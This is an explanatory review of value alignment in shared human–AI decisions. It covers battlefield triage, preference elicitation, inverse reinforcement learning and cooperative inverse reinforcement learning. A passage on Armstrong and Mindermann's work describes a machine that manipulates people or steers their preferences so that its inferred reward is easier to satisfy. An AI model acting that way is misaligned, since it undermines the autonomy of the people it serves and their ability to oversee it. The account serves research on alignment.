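# Value alignment in shared human–AI decisions: eliciting preferences, and what counts as optimal and fair

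## Shared decisions, preferences and utility: the basic ideas

Value alignment is the degree to which the priorities shown in a machine's decisions match those of a specified person or group. It is mainly a subject in computer science, but it borrows from economics, psychology and moral philosophy. It becomes a practical matter when people and a machine make decisions together, because the machine needs some account of what the people want.

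Suppose a medic reaches two wounded soldiers at the same moment and can treat only one first. A machine has both soldiers' vital signs, estimates what treatment would do for each, and either advises the medic or makes the choice itself. The medic is a team member, a person who shares the decision with the machine. The soldiers are affected persons, people whom the decision affects but who have no say in it.

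The example is close to a real programme. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes an effort by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to build algorithms for battlefield triage, which means deciding which casualties get care first. The algorithms are supposed to share certain traits with trusted humans, such as their tolerance for risk or their habit of following rules. A measured trait of this kind is called a decision-maker attribute. The programme also aims to score how closely an algorithm matches a given person. It uses "trust" narrowly, to mean a human's willingness to hand over a difficult decision.

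A "difficult" decision here is one with no right answer. DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024), a podcast episode about the programme, discusses such decisions, and Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, note that expert medics often disagree about them. If every triage case had one correct answer, engineers could score the machine against it without asking what the medic prefers.

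### Who has the final word

The machine can take one of three roles. As a recommender, it suggests one option and the human decides. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) gives a formal model of this role with two features that matter for the medic. She may know things that the algorithm can never observe, and the algorithm may give no recommendation, which forces her to decide without one. *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (2024) places roughly this kind of recommender in disaster triage, where an operator receives the machine's predictions and its estimate of how far to rely on them, then makes the final decision.

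A curator narrows the options, and the human picks from what remains. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, give the example of a map application that shows a few routes out of many. With twelve casualties, a curator might show the medic three names, and she would make the final choice from only those three. A casualty whom the machine leaves off the list can't be chosen to go first, and the medic may never notice that he was left out.

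*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) defines a delegate as a machine that acts without the human reviewing its choice. The human decides only whether to hand the case over, and she has to base that decision on what she can see. If two cases look identical to her, she will hand over both or neither, even when the machine would handle one well and the other badly.

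The same triage software could fill more than one of these roles. Defence Connect's *DARPA developing medical response artificial intelligence* reports that Turek expects the work to support both fully automated decisions and ones that a human can override. With an override, the machine is somewhere between recommender and delegate, since its choice stands unless the medic steps in. The programme has since moved toward delegation. DARPA's *In the Moment teams begin work to understand how humans can develop* (2023) describes a plan to start with triage for small military units and then move on to mass-casualty events. According to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the companies building the algorithms, the second phase began in April 2025, aims at delegation with the human off the loop, and extends to cybersecurity.

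### Values, goals and preferences

Whatever its role, the machine needs a target to match, and researchers have defined that target loosely. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers, 85 of them in full depth, and found that researchers used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. It proposes treating the three terms as separate levels.

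Values are more general and abstract than goals or preferences, and they last from one situation to the next. People use them to judge possibilities and to form goals in a particular context. Preferences are priorities between options or outcomes, based on goals and values. Depending on the context, people can also have preferences among their goals and values. For the medic, the value might be to preserve life, the goal to get everyone in this squad to the field hospital alive, and the preference to treat the chest wound before the leg wound.

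Going down these levels is fairly easy, but coming back up is much harder. Suppose the machine observes that the medic treated the soldier with the chest wound first. She may have done so because he stood to gain the most. The protocol may also rank chest wounds first, or she may already have been treating him when the second soldier arrived, or he may be her friend. Hu and colleagues have separate attributes for these motives: utilitarianism, protocol focus, continuing care and (low) fairness. All four lead to the same choice in this case, but they would lead to different choices if the protocol ranked one soldier first and the other was her friend.

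Choices can also mislead. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, distinguishes revealed preferences, which people show by what they choose, from ideal preferences, which they would have if rational and informed. Circumstances may rule out the option a person wanted, or she may have given up one value for the sake of another. She may also be unsure: in two experiments that Li cites, about half of the participants chose in patterns that standard models of rational preference cannot account for.

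Preference elicitation means learning someone's preferences by asking questions or observing them. Asking people for their reasons helps, but only to a limited extent. McKinlay and colleagues discuss a study by Siebert and colleagues that estimated how users rank their values. Combining users' choices with their stated motivations gave slightly better estimates than the stated motivations alone. Some philosophers object that even well-elicited preferences are no substitute for values.

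### Utility functions and weights

To act on preferences, a machine needs them in a form it can compute with. The usual form is a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the person prefers. The simplest version is linear:

u(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + ... + wd·xd

Here x is an option, x1 to xd are the d features of that option that the designer chose to count, and each w is a weight that represents the importance of one feature. The machine computes u for every option and picks the one with the highest value. That option is optimal only in the sense that it scores highest on u.

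Suppose the medic's machine counts two things, the expected number of lives saved and the expected number of limbs saved. Treating the chest wound first raises that soldier's chance of survival by 40 percentage points and does nothing for anyone's limbs. Treating the leg wound first raises the other soldier's chance of survival by 10 points and his chance of keeping the leg by 80. (The figures are invented for the illustration.)

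| Treat first | x1, lives | x2, limbs | u with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | u with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest wound | 0.4 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Leg wound | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The chest wound is optimal with the first pair of weights and the leg wound with the second, although the medical facts are the same in both columns. The chest wound is optimal whenever 0.4·w1 is greater than 0.1·w1 + 0.8·w2, which means whenever a life counts for more than about 2.7 limbs. Only this ratio matters, because doubling both weights changes every score but not the ranking. The machine therefore learns little from a single choice. If the medic picks the leg wound, the machine learns that she counts a life as no more than about 2.7 limbs, but it needs to ask further questions to find out how much less.

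The linear form fixes one rate of exchange between lives and limbs, however many of each are at stake, so it cannot express an absolute rule such as never abandoning a patient already under treatment. It also ignores whatever the designer left out. Pain, for example, is missing from the table above, and adjusting the two weights cannot account for it. McKinlay and colleagues raise this omission problem for utility functions in general, linear or not: developers reduce goals to a formula that misses part of what people wanted, and a machine that maximises the score then behaves in ways nobody intended. Some researchers keep several utilities separate because they think certain values have no common scale.

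A second medic with different weights adds the problem of aggregation, which means combining several people's preferences into one ranking, utility function or decision. McKinlay and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed avoid this problem by considering only two parties, typically one human and one machine.

### Matching, deciding well and treating people fairly

Once a machine has a utility function and a role, one can ask whether it matches its team members, whether the team decides well, and whether the team's decisions treat the people they affect fairly. The answers can differ, although people often assume that if the machine matches its team members, the team also decides well and fairly.

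Song and colleagues give an example in which a map application helps its user choose better, by her own preferences, when it ranks the routes differently from her. Alice has three possible routes, and only the best one is of any use to her. One time in ten she confuses the best with the second-best, so alone she picks the best route 90% of the time. An application with a different ranking shows her only the best and worst routes. She never confuses those two, so she always picks the best. An application that shared her true ranking would show her the top two, and she would again pick the best route only 90% of the time.

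Greenwood and colleagues cite earlier findings that the algorithm with the highest accuracy on its own does not always give the best results when a human works with it. They illustrate this with a flight-booking agent that nobody uses for business trips. Its designer does better to give up accuracy on business travel and improve it on personal travel, where people do hand over the task. Researchers use the term complementarity when a team outperforms both the human alone and the machine alone.

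Shared decisions should also be fair. The survey *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) sets out three principles from Green and colleagues for people who make decisions with an algorithm's help: they should predict more accurately than they would without it, judge correctly how much to rely on it, and use it without bias by race, gender or similar traits. A team could satisfy the first two and fail the third. Testing for that failure requires a fairness criterion, a testable condition on how decisions or errors fall on different people or groups.

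A variation on the medic's case shows that a machine can match a person's choices exactly and still be unfair. Two soldiers have identical wounds, and treating either one first would save 0.5 lives in expectation. One belongs to the medic's own unit, which she favours. The machine has learned this from her past choices, so its utility function gives a weight of 1 to lives saved and 0.2 to membership of her unit. Her comrade scores 0.7 and the other soldier 0.5. The machine picks her comrade, as she would, and does the same in every later case of this kind. Each pick is optimal on her utility function and saves as many lives in expectation as the alternative, but soldiers from other units always wait because of their unit.

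Researchers have already built machines to do something very like this, for the sake of measurement. Hu and colleagues define fairness as treating people alike whatever their group, identity or past actions, and they count favouring one's own group as unfair. In their test, a language model has to match a target of high or low fairness. When the target is low, the test counts the choice that shows favouritism as correct. The score therefore measures how well the model follows its target, not whether a patient should welcome that.

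The neglect of affected people extends beyond triage. McKinlay and colleagues found that the literature concentrates on developers and users, although other stakeholders may bear the harm. They give the example of a system that leads to harsher jail sentences for a certain group. They consider the system unacceptably misaligned with that group, but a judge who shared its prejudice might see nothing wrong with it.

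### What each kind of evidence can answer

A proof shows what follows from stated assumptions. It can establish that a machine with different preferences is sometimes the better partner, as in Alice's case, but not how often real people resemble Alice. Surveys record people's opinions on what proofs take as given: the weights they put on lives, limbs or waiting time, and the fairness criteria they endorse. A survey of medics gives the machine a target to match, and a survey of patients may give it a different one, but neither shows how well any human–machine team performs.

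Tests on a model measure matching directly, since the researcher sets the target and counts the agreements. They can also reveal unequal treatment in the model's own answers. But because no human takes part, they can't show what a medic would do with the advice. Finding that out requires a controlled experiment, in which some people work with one machine and others with a different one or none. Experiments give the best evidence on whether a machine improves a team's decisions, though the patients in them are often fictional, and researchers must compare results by group to measure fairness. Field studies follow systems in use, where the people affected are real, so they are the place to look for unfair outcomes. The causes are harder to identify, however, because a hospital or court seldom changes only its software.

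McKinlay and colleagues reviewed the literature up to November 2023 and found mostly simulations and theoretical proofs. The studies with human participants concentrated on modelling what users value, and only two had people explore or interact with a system in a way that bore on its alignment. In one of these, by Nikolaidis and colleagues, people worked with a robot that could override their preferences, and the teams did better when the robot adapted to how cooperative its partner was than when it simply obeyed. Methods are also hard to compare because researchers usually invent a new simulation for each paper or reuse one of their own.

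## Theory: learning a person's utility function from answers and choices

A single choice, such as the medic's between the chest wound and the leg wound, only bounds a person's weights. The theory of preference elicitation is largely about how to tighten such bounds with few questions and what happens when the answers contain mistakes.

### Bounding a weight and halving the range

Suppose every triage plan has two scores between 0 and 1, one for lives saved and one for equity, meaning how evenly care reaches the different units. The medic puts a weight of w on lives and 1 − w on equity. The machine doesn't know w, so it asks her to choose between plan A, which scores 0.8 on lives and 0.3 on equity, and plan B, which scores 0.5 and 0.7. (These figures are again invented.) Their utilities are:

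u(A) = 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.5w

u(B) = 0.5w + 0.7(1 − w) = 0.7 − 0.2w

A has the higher utility when 0.7w is greater than 0.4. If she picks A, then w must exceed 4/7, or about 0.57.

That leaves w between 4/7 and 1. The best next question has its tipping point in the middle of this range, at 11/14, or about 0.79. The machine can ask her to choose between plan B and a new plan C, which scores 0.65 on lives and 0.15 on equity. C is better than B by 0.15 on lives and worse by 0.55 on equity, so she should prefer it only if 0.15w is greater than 0.55(1 − w), which means w is above 11/14. Whichever plan she picks, the machine can rule out half of the range. Six questions of this kind shrink its width from 0.43 to less than 0.01. A question with its tipping point at 0.99 would be poor, because she would almost certainly pick B and the machine would learn almost nothing.

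Halving works because the machine makes up the options itself. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) compares this active setting with a passive one, where the pairs come from an outside process, such as a record of past decisions. Suppose that in every recorded pair one plan was better on both lives and equity. The medic would pick that plan whatever her weights, so even a million such records would not reduce the uncertainty about w. Ge and colleagues prove that for many sources of data, no method can recover the weights from a manageable number of passive comparisons without strong extra assumptions, even if the person never makes a mistake. A method that chooses its own questions can recover them, even if some answers are mistaken.

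Predicting choices is easier than recovering weights. With error-free answers, the number of passive comparisons a machine needs to predict further choices from the same source grows only in proportion to the number of features. A delegate could therefore predict the medic's choices very well in routine cases and still have her weights badly wrong. The error would show only in a case where lives and equity conflicted.

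### More than two objectives

With d objectives there are d weights, none of them negative, which sum to 1. For three objectives the possible weights form a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one objective. If the medic prefers outcome x to outcome y, her weights must satisfy

(x1 − y1)·w1 + ... + (xd − yd)·wd ≥ 0

This condition holds on one side of a straight line across the triangle, and the machine discards everything on the other side. With more objectives, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, which is why the technique is called "cutting planes".

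Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, use a version that works from the centre of the remaining region. The algorithm finds a point well clear of all the boundaries, which before the first answer gives everything equal weight. It then constructs two outcomes that the person would value equally if this point were their true weights, and makes them differ in the direction where the weights are most uncertain. The person's answer cuts the region through its centre, and the algorithm finds the centre of what remains. It stops when the region's longest dimension is below a chosen tolerance, ε. The true weights and the estimate both lie inside the region, so they are then less than ε apart.

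Nobody can predict how many questions this will take. A cut may remove much of the region's volume without shortening it, like slicing a plank lengthwise. Zilberstein and colleagues report that the method can stall when they ask for high accuracy.

### Allowing for mistakes

Cuts also make no allowance for mistakes. If the medic picked plan A by accident and her w is really 0.4, the machine has ruled out the true value, and no later question will restore it. One remedy is to add a margin of error, δ, and keep any weights under which the option she chose is worse by no more than δ. With δ = 0.1, her choice of A rules out only values of w below 3/7, instead of those below 4/7. The machine is then less likely to discard the true value, but it has to ask more questions.

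The other remedy is to work with probabilities. The usual tool is the logistic choice model, also known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ·Δu))

Here Δu is u(A) − u(B), and κ measures how consistently the person chooses the option with the higher utility. When the utilities are equal, she picks at random. As the gap widens, she picks the better option more reliably, and a larger κ makes her reliable at smaller gaps. If κ is zero, she picks at random whatever the gap, and as κ becomes very large, the model approaches the hard cut.

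To see how the machine learns from this, suppose it considers only two hypotheses, w = 0.4 and w = 0.8, gives each a probability of one half, and takes κ to be 10. For plans A and B, Δu = 0.7w − 0.4. That is −0.12 under the first hypothesis and 0.16 under the second, so the medic would pick A with probability 0.23 if w = 0.4 and 0.83 if w = 0.8. She picks A. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of w = 0.8 is

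0.5 × 0.83 / (0.5 × 0.83 + 0.5 × 0.23) ≈ 0.78

Now the machine offers plan C against plan B, and she picks B. Under the hard-cut method, her first answer eliminated w = 0.4 and this one eliminates w = 0.8, so neither hypothesis remains. The logistic model keeps both hypotheses, so the machine can continue. Someone with w = 0.8 would be almost indifferent between C and B and would pick B 48% of the time, while someone with w = 0.4 would pick it 94% of the time. The probability of w = 0.8 therefore falls from 0.78 to about 0.65.

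These numbers depend heavily on κ. If the machine had assumed κ = 1, her first choice would have raised the probability of w = 0.8 only to 0.53, and with κ = 50 it would have raised it above 0.99. A machine that overestimates a person's consistency will assign too high a probability to particular weights after a few answers.

If a person makes logistic errors, how often she picks one option over another shows how strongly she prefers it, whereas perfectly consistent answers show only which one she prefers. Ge and colleagues cite a result by Zhu and colleagues that a machine can efficiently recover linear weights even from passive data, provided that the errors are logistic and the options vary enough in every direction. This advantage disappears if the data consist mostly of close calls, because the answers are then nearly random. Ge and colleagues show that in the worst case, the number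 of comparisons needed just to predict choices then grows exponentially as the tolerated error shrinks.

### How many questions it takes

Zilberstein and colleagues prove that any method that always recovers linear weights to within ε from error-free comparisons needs at least on the order of d·log(1/ε) questions in the worst case. In the proof, each question has three possible answers (the first option, the second, or a tie), so Q questions can produce at most 3^Q different sets of answers. There are at least on the order of (1/ε)^(d−1) weight vectors far enough apart that the method must distinguish them. If there are fewer sets of answers than these weight vectors, two people with different weights will give identical answers, and the method must be wrong about one of them.

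For six objectives and ε = 0.05, this comes to about 14 questions, ignoring a constant that the proof doesn't specify. Making the estimate ten times more accurate takes only about ten more. On these assumptions, a person could easily answer enough questions for a system to learn their weights.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that utility is linear. Zilberstein and colleagues also consider utility functions that are merely monotone, meaning that more of any objective is never worse. They prove that finding the outcome with the highest total utility for just two people with such functions can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. The proof uses two people who each approve only of outcomes that do well on certain combinations of half the objectives. There are 20 such combinations with six objectives and 184,756 with twenty. Each person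 has a private list of acceptable combinations, and a classic result in computer science is that two people can't reliably find out whether their lists overlap without exchanging information proportional to the number of possible entries.

This bound applies to exact answers in the worst case, and to a joint decision rather than one person's preferences. But anyone who knew both utility functions could find the best joint outcome immediately, so learning them must be at least as hard. Some structure is therefore necessary, but it doesn't have to be linear, and people's preferences may not be. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) uses a middle option, where utility is a sum of small functions that each depend on a few attributes. The medic could then value an evacuation flight more when a surgeon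 is waiting at the other end, which a linear function with one weight for flights and one for surgeons can't express. As long as each function stays small, the number of unknowns still grows in proportion to the number of attributes.

### Choosing the questions: regret, binary search and a hybrid

A team that needs to make only one decision may not need accurate weights. Under minimax regret, the machine calculates the most utility the person could lose by choosing each option, given the weights that are still possible, and picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss.

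After the medic has chosen A over B, w lies between 4/7 and 1. Suppose there is also a plan D, which scores 0.9 on lives and 0.1 on equity. If the machine picks A, the worst case is w = 1, where D would have been better by 0.1. Picking B could lead to a loss of 0.4. Picking D leads to a loss of at most 0.03, when w is close to 4/7. The machine should therefore choose D, although nobody has asked the medic about it. If the team can accept a loss of 0.03, the machine can stop asking questions, even though w is still known only roughly.

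Critics say minimax regret is too cautious because it guards against the worst weights, however unlikely they are. Adding a third option can also change how it ranks the other two. Boutilier and colleagues reply that the Bayesian alternative needs a believable starting probability for every possible utility function, which is hard to obtain, and that a good average result doesn't help a person whose own result is poor. They also use regret mainly to decide what to ask next, where its caution matters less because a few questions usually make the worst-case regret small.

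Their experiments give a reason not to choose a method by its theoretical guarantee. The "halve largest gap" strategy, which reduces uncertainty evenly over all possible utilities, has the best guarantee. The "current solution" strategy, which concentrates on the unknowns that affect the decision at hand, has weaker guarantees but worked much better in practice. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues report the same pattern in *Regret-Based Utility Elicitation*, where heuristic strategies found optimal or nearly optimal product configurations with far fewer questions than the strategy with a proven guarantee.

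If the machine has to reuse what it learns on a new set of plans, accurate weights are more useful than low regret, which doesn't carry over from today's plans. Ge and colleagues try to learn the weights themselves, using a method that Zilberstein and colleagues call attribute-wise binary search. It needs on the order of d·log(d/ε) questions, close to the theoretical minimum.

Zilberstein and colleagues propose a hybrid method that starts with cutting planes and switches to a second technique, sieving, after a fixed number of questions. If all outcomes are scaled to the same length, the outcome a person likes best points in the same direction as her weights, so sieving finds her weights by searching for her favourite outcome. She sorts a small random sample from a fine grid of candidate outcomes, comparing two at a time. Her answers imply that many other candidates are worse than her current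 favourite, so the algorithm discards them without further questions. Each round removes at least half of the remaining candidates on average, and the cuts from the first phase allow the algorithm to discard more.

They compared the methods on simulated people with six objectives and 20 random sets of weights. Randomly chosen questions failed to reach the required accuracy within 250 attempts. The others did as follows when the simulated answers were free of errors:

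| Method | Limit on the number of questions, provable in advance | Questions in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | none | more than the hybrid |
| Cutting planes | none | up to about 50 |
| Sieving | order of d²·log²(1/ε)·log(d·log(1/ε)) | over 100 at high accuracy |
| Attribute-wise binary search | order of d·log(d/ε) | about the same as the hybrid |
| Hybrid | as for sieving, plus the fixed first phase | fewer than all except binary search |

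Minimax regret is at a disadvantage in this comparison because the task was to recover the weights rather than to find one good decision.

The ranking changes when the simulated people make mistakes. Binary search lost the most accuracy, and the hybrid's error was 30% smaller. This is why Zilberstein and colleagues chose the hybrid for their study of heart-transplant priorities with real people. But at the highest noise level, the errors of both the hybrid and plain cutting planes were as large as almost 0.35. That is up to seven times the target of 0.05, and corresponds to weights that are off by as much as 20 degrees. The proofs for the hybrid also assume error-free answers. During sieving, the algorithm chains many comparisons, so small errors can add up. A stricter rule for discarding candidates limits this buildup, but then the guarantee on the number of questions no longer automatically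 holds.

The simulated people also had linear utilities, and their mistakes were random, equally likely to favour either option and never larger than a fixed size. Both properties make a utility function easier to learn, but real people may not have them.

### Inferring preferences from behaviour

Medics in the field have little time for questionnaires, so a machine may have to learn by watching them. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. The machine then works out a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, that collects as much reward as possible over time. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) explains the inverse problem, in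 which the machine observes behaviour, assumes that it is optimal for some unknown reward function, and looks for a reward function that would produce it.

This is the same inference as before, with whole courses of action in place of plans A and B. A popular version assumes that people choose a course of action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If only two courses are available, that rule is the logistic formula again:

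P(A) = exp(κ·u(A)) / (exp(κ·u(A)) + exp(κ·u(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ·Δu))

The Bayesian update doesn't change either, but the machine has to know more beforehand. If the medic walks past one casualty to reach another, the machine must work out what would have happened if she had stopped, and compare the two results under every hypothesis about her weights. To do this, it needs a good model of the battlefield and of what she believed at the time.

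Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues apply the idea to values. They give each value its own reward, represent a person's value system as a set of weights on those rewards, and learn the weights from demonstrations. In one of their two simulated test cases, drivers choose routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's, where the values are correlated. This raises the passive-data problem again, because if the safest route is usually also the quickest, watching drivers take it reveals little about how they would trade safety against time. They also use a related method in which the machine again asks questions, this time learning from comparisons between two whole courses of action.

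Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each does not change which behaviour is optimal. Some of it disappears if the machine has data on the person's behaviour in enough different situations. Researchers have also added criteria for choosing among the remaining candidates, such as preferring a reward function whose optimal policy produces the same average features as the observed behaviour. All of this assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal, or nearly so.

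### Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from errors

People's mistakes are often systematic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a machine could learn about a person if it made no assumptions about how rational she is. They model her as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions, biases included. The machine sees only the resulting policy, p(R). To make its task as easy as possible, they assume it knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

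Even then it can't recover R, because for any reward function there is some planner that turns it into the observed behaviour. Take a medic who always treats the most badly wounded first. She may want to save lives and be good at it, or want to lose lives and be so bad at it that she saves them every time. She may also want nothing and act from habit, or care only about performing, in each situation, the exact action that she does perform. All four explanations fit her past behaviour equally well and imply the same future behaviour, so further observation can't distinguish them. The difference matters once the machine acts for her, because a machine that adopted the second explanation would try to lose lives. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

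Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help a machine rule out the absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The program for the medic who wants the opposite and always fails is hardly longer than the one for the competent medic, because the two differ by only two minus signs. The explanations from habit and from "wanting to do whatever she does" are among the shortest, since they follow almost directly from the behaviour. A realistic account of a human is probably longer, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

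They argue for that last step but don't prove it, and they label it a conjecture. The results also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is one character long. Neither caveat helps a machine much in practice.

The elicitation methods above avoid the problem because their designers built in the missing assumptions. The logistic formula gives the same probabilities if κ and Δu both change sign, so no number of answers could rule out a medic who prefers fewer lives saved and usually picks the plan she likes less. The designers ruled her out in advance by requiring that weights not be negative and that κ be positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational "normative assumptions", and no observation can supply them. They argue that people must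 already share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

The assumption that mistakes are random is more doubtful than the assumption that medics want to save lives. Suppose the medic tends to treat whoever is shouting loudest because the noise draws her attention, though she would rather not. If loudness is one of the features in the model, the machine will give it a positive weight, and that estimate will become more certain with every case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues showing that repeated errors of this sort mislead methods that assume random noise. Evans and colleagues instead build particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, into the model and estimate them together with the preferences. This can correct only for biases that somebody has thought of. A more flexible approach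 starts by assuming that people are nearly rational and then adjusts the model of their planning to fit what they do.

A machine could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a very strong hand who calls a bet from a very confident opponent. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite aims lead to the same action through different reasoning, so anyone who could read her reasoning could tell which aim she had. Reading a human's reasoning requires knowing which brain processes stand for which ideas. Asking her is easier, but in this framework her answer is just more behaviour, and the machine has to assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind. Armstrong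 and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgments of their own values change with the order of the questions.

The difficulty grows when the machine influences the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they like the products. They also show that a machine that maximises its best estimate of a person's reward can gain by changing what she does. If she is not fully rational, it satisfies the preferences it has inferred for her better by taking over her decisions. If it is unsure what she wants, it may do better still by steering her towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

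## Theory: when a machine that shares a person's preferences is the better teammate

Elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning treat the person as a source of data. The machine estimates her weights from her answers or actions, then uses them. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that the person and the machine can do better by working as a team. Their example is a robot that watches someone make coffee. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she makes it efficiently, as if she were alone, but an efficient demonstration teaches the robot little. The robot would learn more if she explained the steps and showed it where the spare supplies are, and if it asked her what the button with the steam symbol does.

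### A game with one shared reward

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game with two players, a human and a robot. Its rules specify the possible situations, the actions open to each player, how those actions change the situation, and the reward. The reward, R(s, aH, aR; θ), depends on the situation s, the human's action aH, the robot's action aR, and θ, which represents the human's preferences, such as her weights on lives and equity. She knows θ from the start, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. In every round, both players act, see what the other did, and earn the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward.

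The robot's fixed aim is for the person to get what she wants. If she wants coffee, the robot tries to help her get it, but doesn't come to want coffee itself. It gets better at helping as it learns what she wants. Because the robot and the person earn the same reward, both gain when the robot understands her better, so teaching and learning appear in the solution without anyone having programmed them as goals.

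Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot watches her, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this behaviour concludes that θ is below 0.5, acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1, but the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51.

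She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The same calculation favours one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). Someone who thought only of her own turn would choose one of each only at exactly 0.5. Experienced users are therefore likely to break a designer's assumption that people demonstrate what is best for the task alone.

One can work out the value of a question in the same way. If the robot has seen nothing, its average for θ is 0.5 and it can expect a reward of 50. Suppose it can ask whether she prefers paperclips. Her answer moves the average to 0.75 or 0.25, and 90 items of the preferred kind then give an expected reward of 67.5. The robot should ask if doing so reduces the reward by less than 17.5.

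In a larger test, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated demonstrations on a grid where some areas carried higher rewards. The demonstration that was best for the task went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. An instructive demonstration visited both good areas. Across 500 random sets of preferences, robots that saw instructive demonstrations estimated the rewards better and earned more afterwards. An algorithm produced both kinds of demonstration, but there is also some evidence from people. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes work in which machines estimated rewards better from people who were deliberately showing a task than from people who were just doing it.

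Finding the best pair of policies takes a lot of computation. The robot only needs to track its current belief about θ, which simplifies the problem, but the first method's running time still grew exponentially with the number of possible preferences. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed that exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. In its solutions, the human still teaches the robot, and the robot interprets the human's actions as teaching.

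A more basic difficulty is that the best pair of policies requires the players to have coordinated before the game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". A person may also find it harder to teach a task optimally than to demonstrate it nearly optimally, because a teacher must also think about how the robot learns, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes.

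The game does not protect anyone who is not a player. If the medic's θ includes a bonus for soldiers from her own unit, then in a good solution she quickly teaches the machine that bonus and the machine applies it.

### When the person misjudges the machine

A person can teach a machine her preferences only if she has a fair idea of how it will behave. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue that people often misstate their goals because they are wrong about what the machine can do or will do. For example, a user who wants good tea asks a household robot for a cup of tea and doesn't think to mention quality. The robot uses the nearest leaves, which are poor, and so fulfils the request as she worded it without giving her what she wanted.

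Suppose she also gives instructions: fetch the ladder, climb it, get the good leaves, make the tea. She doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. The robot can't follow her plan, but it can still learn about her goal from it. If the robot knows what she believes about it, it can simulate the plan as she imagines it and list everything that would be true at the end: the tea is ready, the leaves are good, the ladder is by the cupboard. Her true goal includes what she asked for and possibly other items on this list, but nothing else.

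The robot then asks her about single items on the list to find out which ones she cares about, starting with those it expects to learn the most from. Asking "is that all you want?" won't work, since she would never mention that tea needs water. The robot stops when it has a plan that covers everything she has confirmed and everything it hasn't asked about, or when it finds that no plan can satisfy her.

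In tests on 25 standard planning problems with simulated users, the method needed no questions in 13. It saved few questions in several others, including a logistics problem where it asked an average of 10.8 out of a possible 12. Mechergui and Sreedharan also assume that the robot already has an accurate model of what the user believes about the robot, which may be as hard to obtain as her goal.

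People can also be wrong about what a machine has understood so far. Earlier versions of CIRL let the human read the robot's current belief directly. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) have a simulated human infer it with a particle filter, a standard technique for tracking something hidden. She keeps 100 guesses about the robot's belief. After each robot action, she gives more weight to the guesses under which that action was likely, then draws a new set of 100 in proportion to the weights. She chooses her next action based on what she thinks the robot still doesn't know. In two simulated tasks, cooking and moving around a grid, the robot came closer to her preferences than under three rival methods.

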